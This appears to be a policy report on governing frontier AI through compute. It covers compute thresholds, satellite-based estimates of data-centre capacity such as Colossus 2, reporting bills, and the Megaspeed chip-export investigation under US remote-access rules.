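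When almost nothing about a model is public, researchers can estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, they fit an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known training compute, then look up how much compute usually goes with the closed model's score. This works best if the closed model was about as efficient to train as the models used to fit the curves. Epoch AI warns against using the results to study how compute relates to benchmark performance, because the reasoning would be circular. A regulator who uses compute as a stand-in for capability faces the same problem, because an estimate derived from benchmark scores adds no information about capability beyond the scores themselves.

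All of these estimates also come late. A model usually enters the database only after its developer has announced it, and a model that stays inside the company may never enter it. Outside estimates can help officials check a company's report or identify a company that failed to file a required one, but they can't replace notification before training.

### How fast training compute grows

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.6 a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate it increases tenfold every 18 months. A threshold that only today's largest run meets would, 18 months from now, be a tenth of the compute used in the largest run.

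In May 2025, Epoch's researchers projected how many notable models would exceed 10²⁶ operations in training. Their three scenarios differ in how much developers invest, how many notable models appear and how many of these use close to as much compute as the largest training run.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
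| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

The researchers lowered their investment assumptions after calculating that the original ones would require an unreasonable amount of electricity in 2030. The aggressive scenario still includes a trillion-dollar cluster, which seems plausible only as an upper limit. The counts also leave out models that companies never disclose, and they treat a model and its later retrained versions as one. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 count as one model because DeepSeek built R1 from V3.

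A regulator can respond by hiring enough staff to handle hundreds of models or by raising the threshold. In the median scenario, only about 11 of the notable models released in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of that year's largest run, so a threshold that moved with the frontier would keep the workload manageable. Whether it would still cover the dangerous models depends on how closely compute tracks capability.

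### The case for compute as a proxy

The strongest argument for a compute threshold is that a company knows its compute budget before it starts training. Belfield writes that regulating according to capabilities and risks would be more direct, but that people often discover a model's capabilities only after training, or even after release. By then, a thief may already have copied the weights.

Meta's planning for its flagship Llama 3 model supports the idea that compute can partly predict performance. Its researchers trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² operations and used the results to predict the flagship's score on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school-level science. Although the flagship took several thousand times as much compute as the largest of the small models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the prediction was only slightly too low. But Meta was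 predicting a test score for models trained on its own data. A regulator would want to know about skills such as planning a cyberattack, and to compare models from different companies.

Compute thresholds also make it easy for small developers to tell whether a rule applies to them. The Grok 4 estimate works out at about $2 per H100-hour. At that price and 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs nearly $140 million. A university or start-up with a few million dollars can tell that it is far below that level without hiring a lawyer.

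Toner and Fist make a similar case in their summary of workshops that two Washington think tanks, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Center for a New American Security, held early in the debate. They add that compute is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. This is true for a developer, which has the logs, but the GPT-4 estimate shows that outsiders find compute much harder to measure and verify. A threshold therefore works best together with a duty to report.

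In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute is currently the most suitable initial filter for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks and can be measured early and verified by outsiders. They also consider it an imperfect proxy and would not use it alone to decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. In their scheme, crossing the threshold leads to a notification and then to tests of the model, and the test results inform the choice of safeguards.

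### Where the proxy fails

Hooker is much more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that people overestimate their ability to predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She concludes that the thresholds governments have adopted are short-sighted and likely to fail.

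Meta's Llama models provide evidence for both positions. Meta released a first generation in April 2024 and a second in July. Meta's scores below are percentages on a test of general knowledge (MMLU), a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and competition mathematics (MATH). The compute figures for the smaller models are based on an assumed 15 trillion training tokens.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | GPQA | MATH |
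|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (April) | 7.2 × 10²³ | 68.5 | 34.6 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (July) | 7.2 × 10²³ | 69.4 | 30.4 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3 70B (April) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 82.0 | 39.5 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (July) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 83.6 | 46.7 | 68.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 87.3 | 50.7 | 73.8 |

Within the July generation, models trained with more compute scored higher on every test. But the small July model did slightly better in mathematics than an April model trained with nine times as much compute. Most of the improvement probably came after pre-training, since the small April and July models had identical MMLU scores before post-training. Meta also used its 405B model to improve the smaller ones during post-training. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The small model therefore benefited from compute that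 is not counted in its own total.

Better algorithms have a similar effect across the whole field. Barnett's range for the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability is a factor of 3 to 60, and the actual rate matters greatly for a fixed threshold. At the lower rate, an ability that requires 10²⁶ operations today would require 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, which would cost about $15 million at the Grok 4 price. At the higher rate, it would require 2.8 × 10²², at a cost of about $40,000. The higher rate seems unlikely to hold for every ability at once. The estimates may be so far apart partly because abilities improve at different rates. In the Llama scores, mathematics improved greatly within three months, while general knowledge hardly changed.

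A regulator revising a compute threshold can't use one number to cover both meanings of "frontier AI" that Toner and Fist distinguish: models at the cutting edge, and models above some fixed level of risk. A threshold meant to cover the cutting edge should rise with the largest training runs, by a factor of about 100 in three years at the current rate. If the concern is a particular danger, such as help with a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less compute to reach, by a factor of 27 in three years even at Barnett's lower rate. Toner and Fist prefer the first meaning because the abilities of the most advanced models are the least certain, but that leaves older dangers to some other rule.

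Reinforcement learning makes total training compute harder to estimate. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each problem and the developer trains it on the best one. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token. For each token in the chosen attempt, then, generating ten attempts of equal length takes about 20 operations per parameter, and training on the chosen one takes another six. An analyst who applied the 6 × N × D formula to the training text alone would miss 20 of the 26 operations, or about 77%.

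Training compute doesn't include the computation a model does when people use it. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations to generate each token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 8 × 10¹⁴. A reasoning model of the same size that worked through 100,000 tokens before answering would use 100 times as much, and might solve much harder problems as a result.

Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that pre-training might be reaching its limits, partly because good training text was running out, and that regulators would lose track of the frontier as companies turned to reasoning instead. He cited an estimate that the world's stock of text was 300 trillion tokens, when leading models used about 15 trillion. Meta's researchers found that the best number of training tokens grows roughly with compute to the power of 0.53. By that rule, going from 15.6 trillion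 tokens to 300 trillion would take about 265 times as much compute. If compute kept growing 4.6-fold a year, it would reach that level in under four years. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, from China, already used 36 trillion tokens according to *UberWeb*, so 15 trillion was not the limit, though much of the remaining text may be of poor quality.

Later events partly supported him. A month after his draft, xAI released Grok 3, so pre-training runs had not stopped growing. But xAI's launch presentation showed Grok 4 with no more pre-training than Grok 3, and GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 with less total training compute.

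A threshold can also change how companies behave. Toner and Fist compare it to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large payments into smaller ones. A developer could try to present one long training effort as several separate models. How well that works depends on how the law treats a model built from an earlier one. A company has little reason to rearrange its training to avoid sending a notice, but much more if crossing the threshold could delay a release by months.

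Much of Hooker's disagreement with Heim and Koessler therefore depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. If crossing it triggers only a notice and a test, including a harmless model adds little burden. Missing a dangerous one can still cause great harm, and gains from distillation, reasoning and better algorithms make such misses more likely over time. Toner and Fist list benchmark scores, development cost and the number of users as additional criteria, and would let the regulator update them regularly. Benchmark scores would have shown the improvement in the small Llama model, but only after Meta had trained it.

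## Data centres: measuring capacity from satellite images and permits

Estimates of training compute usually appear after a developer has announced its model, but the data centre is visible much sooner. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. During that time, satellites photograph them, local authorities publish permits for them and their owners often talk about them. Epoch AI combines these sources in an open database, which in late November 2026 covered 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts (GW).

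### Finding and recognising a site

Analysts first have to learn that a site exists. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media as starting points. For example, after the *New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched satellite images of Madison County, found buildings on a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched them to a known Amazon data centre in Indiana.

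From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory, except for its combination of cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are coarse but frequent, so they are good for working out when land was cleared and roofs were completed. To count fans, the researchers buy commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. They sometimes add thermal images from drones, which help show whether a data centre is operating.

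Permits add details that satellite images lack. A data centre normally needs an air-quality permit because its diesel generators pollute, and the permit lists the number of generators and the power of each. Owners often install enough generators to power the whole site at peak demand, though this is becoming less common at the largest AI data centres. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

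The equipment on a site can differ from what the permit allows. xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, originally had a permit for 15 gas turbines. Aerial photographs showed 35 at the peak, according to the data vendor Cleanview.

### From fans to megawatts

Almost all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much computing a building can support. Epoch's researchers studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space and the number and diameter of its fans. They then calculate:

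IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

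A permit document for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the model. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 MW. The permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, every three gallons per minute carry away 4,396 watts of heat, so this flow implies a capacity of 211.7 MW, less than 1% above the model's estimate.

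If the analysts know which chips a site contains, they can use a second method:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI considers this method more reliable, but companies rarely publish the chip count.

### Colossus 2

Colossus 2, also in Memphis, is one of the sites whose capacity the company did publish. Elon Musk's xAI began the project, and his company SpaceX has owned it since acquiring xAI in February 2026. Musk announced in January 2026 that the site had reached 1 GW, but a satellite image released by Epoch's researchers suggested that it had only 350 MW of cooling, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

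The company's own figures later supported the image. SpaceX had to file a registration document with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public. An amended version, the *S-1/A*, describes the chips at Colossus 2 in three groups. The power per chip in the last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Nvidia chips | Number | "Compute power" | Power per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
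| GB200, first cluster | About 110,000 | About 210 MW | 1.9 kW |
| GB300, second cluster | 110,000 | 220 MW | 2.0 kW |
| GB300, next phase | At least 220,000 | Over 400 MW | 1.8 kW |
| **Total** | **440,000** | **830 MW** | **1.9 kW** |

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) interprets "compute power" as the power of the AI servers. Multiplying 830 MW by 1.14 gives 946 MW of IT power, an estimate that had not changed by September. The third group was only planned when SpaceX filed the document. Epoch concluded that the company had carried out the plan by mid-June, because the cooling equipment could then support about 850 MW and the power supply about 900 MW. Both figures are somewhat below 946 MW but far above the 490 MW that the first two groups need.

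On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind an Amazon site at New Carlisle with 1,037 MW. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which made it the largest known AI data centre. The new estimate is harder to confirm. *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026) reports that the local utility connected the site to the grid around that time. Musk said the connection would add almost a gigawatt, but the utility did not confirm the amount. Skidmore also found it unclear how much of the company's computing equipment around Memphis was running and how much was installed without power.

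### From megawatts to operations

Dividing 946 MW by 1.9 kW gives about 500,000 chips, which is somewhat too high because the 946 MW includes equipment outside the AI servers that the 1.9 kW leaves out. Accounting for that equipment with the factor of 1.14 raises the IT power per chip to about 2.15 kW and brings the count back to 440,000.

The name GB200 can also lead to miscounting. Strictly, it refers to a module with two chips, but Epoch AI finds that companies usually mean single chips when they say how many GB200s they have. An analyst who takes the name literally could therefore double the count.

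Epoch AI puts the site's peak speed at 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second with 8-bit numbers, or 5 × 10¹⁵ per chip. With 16-bit numbers the speed is about half that, 2.5 × 10¹⁵. At 40% utilisation:

440,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 = 4.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s

10²⁶ ÷ (4.4 × 10²⁰) ≈ 227,000 seconds, or 2.6 days

Other assumptions change the answer by a day or so. Each row below keeps the 40% utilisation.

| Assumption | Chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
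|---|---|---|
| 946 MW at 1.9 kW per chip, 16-bit numbers | 498,000 | 2.3 days |
| Chip count from SpaceX's filing, 16-bit numbers | 440,000 | 2.6 days |
| Chip count from SpaceX's filing, 8-bit numbers | 440,000 | 1.3 days |
| 1,246 MW, same kind of chip, 16-bit numbers | About 580,000 | 2.0 days |

The 8-bit row may be closest to current practice, since Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers. The 40% figure is a guess in every row. All four rows are also calculated as if every chip worked on the same training run, although owners can divide a site among many jobs and customers.

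At most sites, analysts don't know which chips are installed. They infer the type from what the owner is thought to have bought, assuming that chips go into use about three months after the sale. The resulting estimate of computing capacity can be far off even when the power estimate is sound. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) records a revision on 6 November to the figures for a Huawei data centre in Wuhu, China. Epoch had assumed that the site contained only one type of Huawei chip and now assumed a mixture, including older Huawei chips and some from Nvidia. The power estimate fell by 1%, from 199 to 197 MW, but the estimated computing capacity fell by 45%, from the equivalent of 97,000 H100s to 53,000.

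### How accurate and complete the estimates are

According to Epoch AI, 80% of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 946 MW, that means a true value between 676 and 1,324 MW. The estimate for Colossus 2 is probably more certain, because it comes from a chip count. The margin of error is too wide to tell whether Colossus 2 or New Carlisle was larger in early November.

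The margin of error in capacity estimates hardly matters for most decisions about thresholds. If the true capacity of Colossus 2 were higher or lower than the estimated 946 MW by a factor of 1.4, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take between 1.9 and 3.7 days.

The model has been checked against only a few known sites, with encouraging results. In two cases Epoch's researchers obtained the true cooling capacity, and the model's estimate was almost exactly right. Where they had another reference value, such as an estimate of IT power from the number of chips, the model's estimate was 77% to 118% of that value. However, they had adjusted the model partly to fit these reference values, so its errors at new sites may be larger. They estimated 340 MW for Colossus 1. When Anthropic arranged to use the site, the announced capacity was more than 300 MW, with over 220,000 chips, which Epoch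 considers roughly consistent with its estimate.

Misreading an image can cause a much larger error. Epoch's researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The cooling model doesn't work on standard Amazon buildings because they have no obvious fans outside, yet one such building can house tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Forecasts can also be wrong because the owner changes its plans.

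The database covers about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%. The interval is wide because Epoch's researchers estimate the world total from chip sales. They focus on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will reach roughly 100 MW of IT power, with a lower cutoff outside the United States. A 100 MW site would hold about 46,500 chips like those in Colossus 2 and could perform 10²⁶ operations in 25 days. Some sites too small for the database could therefore train a model above the threshold in the American reporting rule.

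### What the figures are good for

Capacity data help a government work out who could train a frontier model, but they rule out fewer developers than they once did. The average site in the database has about 159 MW and, if it had the newest chips, could reach 10²⁶ operations in 16 days. When the cluster trigger was proposed in 2024, meeting it took about 100,000 H100s, but it would take only about 40,000 of the newer chips and 86 MW. A site's size is more useful for identifying who could go far beyond a threshold. In 90 days, the 440,000 chips at Colossus 2 could perform 3.4 × 10²⁷ operations, 34 times the American threshold. Few companies can afford such a site, whose cost Epoch AI puts at $35.8 billion.

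Governments can also use satellite images to estimate the capacity of data centres abroad, where they can't compel anyone to report. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. That comparison can help officials judge whether export controls on chips are working, although the Wuhu revision is a reason to treat the percentage with caution.

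Grid planners need to know total facility power, including cooling. Epoch AI estimates it at 20.4 GW for the 99 sites, nearly twice New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. Average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. If that range holds for the whole group, the sites use about 12 to 16 GW on average. Utilities have to plan for both the peak and the average.

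A security agency can use the same data to decide which sites to protect first, and an inspectorate can use it to decide which to visit. Both would have to update their lists often. Epoch AI reports that the largest site's power has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, and its computing capacity every seven months since August 2024. Computing capacity grows faster because newer chips do more work per watt. A fixed legal threshold in megawatts therefore corresponds to more and more computing capacity over time.

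A government that wanted to rely on such estimates would need its own image analysts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. A comparable model by the research firm SemiAnalysis is available only to paying customers.

### Official energy and environmental reports

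A law could require operators to report metered electricity use, which could replace estimates made by counting cooling fans in satellite images. In June 2026, Representative Don Beyer introduced H.R. 9183, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, for himself and Representative Nanette Barragán. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes its terms. The bill covers any facility, or connected group of facilities, that houses AI infrastructure and has a peak load or rated capacity above 50 MW. Operators would send annual reports on their environmental impacts to the Environmental Protection Agency, which would publish them without confidential commercial information. The agency could fine an operator whose report was more than six months late, but the bill sets no amount and provides no extra money for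 the work.

The bill's 50 MW threshold would cover many sites too small for Epoch's database. If 50 MW is the total load and the peak PUE is 1.4, about 36 MW remain for computing, enough for about 16,600 of the newer chips. These chips would need about ten weeks to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the bill would cover most single sites that could complete such a run in a reasonable time.

Annual reports would be slow for this purpose. Colossus 2 grew from an estimated 239 MW to 946 MW between mid-January and mid-June 2026, and a yearly report might not have shown any of that growth until months later. The bill also requires information on environmental impacts, so an operator could comply without naming its chips or customers.

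The bill was still in committee in late November. Both it and a Senate version will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for data-centre legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain under divided government. Another bill, H.R. 9340, sets its threshold at 100 MW and concerns who pays for grid upgrades. It passed the House by 417 votes to 3 in September and then stalled in the Senate.

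The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report their energy use and other environmental figures to a European database every year. That threshold is about a hundredth of the one in H.R. 9183, and it applies to all kinds of data centres. European officials should therefore receive figures for nearly every large AI site, mixed in with many that run ordinary websites and company software. The scheme measures energy efficiency and does not record who is training a model.

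Some researchers worry that a developer could escape rules written for large clusters by spreading a training run over several smaller sites. They recommend supporting those rules with whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and thresholds for a cluster's memory as well as its compute.

### Who is using the chips

Satellite images and energy reports don't show whose software is running in a data centre. Epoch AI used business announcements and filings to identify three users of Colossus 2: SpaceX's AI business, Anthropic and the programming-software company Cursor. According to a passage from SpaceX's registration document quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at both Colossus sites until May 2029. Either side may end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The passage also says that SpaceX was training its next model, Grok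 5, at Colossus 2.

Without such a document, analysts have to guess. In October, Epoch AI's researchers named Meta as the user of a data centre in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and marked the entry "speculative". Even when analysts know the customers, they often can't tell how the customers divide the chips, or whether the chips are training a model or answering questions from the public. Epoch assumes that Anthropic began using Colossus 1 around the start of June 2026, but the only change its researchers noted in the satellite images between February and mid-June was a set of solar panels next to the building.

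## Chips and cloud customers: the Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International is a Singapore-based company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out computing time on them. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and American investigators suspect that Megaspeed helped Chinese companies get around the restrictions. It could have done so by smuggling chips to them, or by letting them use chips in data centres outside China over the internet. Satellite images can't establish whether it did either. The American government has disclosed no charges, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

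### What the records show

Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) cites business filings showing that Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, while its revenue rose from zero to $294 million. The cash-flow statement lists only $844,555 of investment spending in 2024 and $10 million of new financing the year before, far too little to pay for $3 billion in assets. Supplier credit, leases or advance payments from customers could explain the difference, but the published figures don't show who provided the money.

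Megaspeed was founded in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. According to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, it split from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, and then quickly bought $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Most came through the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US sanctions for aiding the Chinese military.

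The American government confirmed its investigation of Megaspeed on 16 November 2026. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 over suspected transfer* gives the dates from a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments. Commerce opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. The same month, agents of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

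Nvidia's list binds only Nvidia, whereas the Entity List, a public blacklist kept by BIS, applies to every seller of goods covered by American export rules. BIS did not add Megaspeed to it until 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to the company. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the department later handed over the case. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. Officials had known enough to inspect Megaspeed more than a year before they restricted it.

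BIS listed six other companies at the same time. Anyone sending goods covered by the rules to any of the seven now needs a licence, which officials will normally refuse. The stated reason, quoted in The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*, is a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting chips to unauthorised users. The listing is a judgement about risk and does not establish that Megaspeed diverted any chips.

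### The allegations and the answers

The public evidence of smuggling is circumstantial. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its declared data-centre capacity seemed to account for (cited in Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*). This comparison requires very little data. Suppose a company spends $2 billion on chips at $40,000 each, including a share of the server. That buys 50,000 chips, which need about 65 MW, since an H100 server draws 1.3 kW per chip. If the company's declared sites can supply only 40 MW, they have room for about 31,000 chips, and the other 19,000 must be somewhere else. (The price and the 40 MW are invented.) The missing chips could be in China, or in a warehouse waiting for a building to open.

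The other allegation is that Megaspeed rented its chips to Chinese companies. The *New York Times* reported both possibilities in October 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. US officials also suspect a former Megaspeed executive of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies.

Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including American export controls. LB.ua (2026), citing the BBC, reports that the company has opened an internal investigation. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion. Its decision to stop selling to Megaspeed is consistent with that statement, since a seller can drop a customer as a precaution. Singapore's police are investigating suspected breaches of domestic law. Singapore does not enforce other governments' export controls, but it does prosecute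 fraud, such as when a buyer lies to a supplier.

Apex Enterprise Solutions, another of the blacklisted companies, belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Apex obtains computing capacity in Southeast Asia for its parent. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and denied that Apex had diverted restricted chips, according to Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*. The report and the denial can both be true, because a company can rent computing time without taking possession of any chips.

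The effect of the blacklisting is also disputed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, points out that BIS left out the footnote that usually extends such bans to foreign-made goods containing American technology. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that BIS rejects this reading and considers any export of advanced AI chips to Megaspeed unlawful, wherever the chips are made.

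### Four questions, four sets of records

Officials looking into Megaspeed have to establish who bought the chips, where the chips are, who ultimately owns the buyer and who rents the computing time.

| Question | Record that would answer it | Who holds it | What is public about Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who bought the chips?** | Invoices and serial numbers, from the chip maker to the final buyer | Nvidia, server makers and resellers | About $2 billion of purchases, mostly through Inspur's American subsidiary |
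| **Where are they?** | Customs and delivery papers, site inventories, location checks | Customs agencies, shippers and data-centre operators | A reported gap between imports and declared capacity |
| **Who owns the buyer?** | Share registers, traced up to whoever is in control | Company registries for the first layer; banks, lawyers and the owners themselves for the rest | Swiftdata, another Singapore company, owns all of it |
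| **Who rents the computing time?** | Contracts, payments and usage logs | The data-centre operator and any reseller | No customer list |

Invoices are a poor guide to where chips are sent. According to Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2025, customers billed in Singapore accounted for about 18% of revenue, but shipments to Singapore made up less than 2%. Many companies handle their invoices there and have the goods sent elsewhere.

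Nvidia often doesn't know the final buyer either. It sells chips to server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, which sell finished servers to data centres directly or through intermediaries. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) cites a report that Nvidia asked both companies to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they bought. Such an audit can only show whether chips are missing on the day of the visit.

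Megaspeed's ownership is difficult to trace beyond Swiftdata, which was founded only in October 2023 and describes its main business as hosting services. The same two Singaporean citizens are the only listed officers of both companies, but officers need not be owners, so this does not show who owns Swiftdata.

Rental records are the hardest to replace with outside evidence. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips there, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used to* (2025). An inspector could have confirmed that every chip was still in that data centre without learning who was using them.

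### How many chips, and how many smuggled

Estimates of how AI chips are divided mostly show where the chips are, so a cluster in Malaysia with Chinese customers counts as Malaysian. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China. Companies owned about 80% of the total, up from 40% in 2019, and governments and universities owned most of the rest. These shares are approximate because the dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance.

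Licensing records give firmer numbers for legal sales, but they only show what officials allowed. In December 2025, the American government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to records released by a congressional committee. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped its H200 shipments to China. Counting approvals as deliveries would therefore have overstated China's supply by hundreds of thousands of chips.

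The best-known estimate of chip smuggling, from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If the chips were all H100s in one cluster, 10,000 of them would take over nine months to perform 10²⁶ operations, while 140,000 would take three weeks. Smuggled chips are more likely to be scattered among many buyers, which makes them less useful for a single large training run, but buyers can still use them for inference.

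Prosecutions give only a lower limit on the amount of chip smuggling. American authorities under the Trump administration have charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling semiconductors worth billions of dollars, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. The number of people charged depends on how hard officials look, so an increase could mean more smuggling or better enforcement.

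### Why renting was allowed

For years, American export rules covered chips but not remote access to them. BIS advised in 2009 that selling computing capacity over the internet was not an export, because the customer received no hardware, software or technology. It confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In October 2023, BIS restricted chip exports to countries other than China if the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but it did not explain whether this applied to chips rented by a Chinese company.

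The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have demanded much more information. It required a licence for advanced chips almost anywhere in the world, exempted 18 allies and small orders, and set a cap for many other countries. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the rule also created programmes for approved data-centre operators because one party may own the building, another the chips, and a third may be able to use them.

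Buyers in allied countries would have had to certify that they would not rent the chips to outsiders for training the most advanced models. The rule (BIS, 2025) required sellers to file these certificates with the government only for buyers whose chips together reached a total processing performance (TPP) of 253 million. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the filing threshold corresponds to about 16,000 H100s. Halving the number of bits doubles the chip's speed and leaves its TPP unchanged, which avoids the ambiguity in the 2024 draft reporting rule.

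The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. For the next 18 months, Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent them. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how demand moved to data centres in neighbouring countries as a result.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the site provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. These companies include subsidiaries based elsewhere whose parent is in one of those countries. Linked data centres are treated as a single site. BIS (2026) wrote that the rule came from the Treasury and the National Security Council, which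 is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation.

The threshold equals about 760 H100s, or about 300 of the newer chips at Colossus 2. That is far too few for a frontier training run, since 760 H100s at 40% utilisation would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The low threshold makes it harder for a large customer to hide by splitting its work among many data centres. But nobody could find a breach from a satellite image, because 300 of the newer chips would draw only about 0.65 MW and take up a small corner of one building.

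The rule therefore depends on the operator's knowledge of its customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the records BIS expects suppliers to obtain and keep, including evidence of how the operator checks who directly or indirectly owns its customers. If the operator refuses to provide this information, the law presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This gives suppliers a reason to ask, since they can no longer protect themselves by not knowing.

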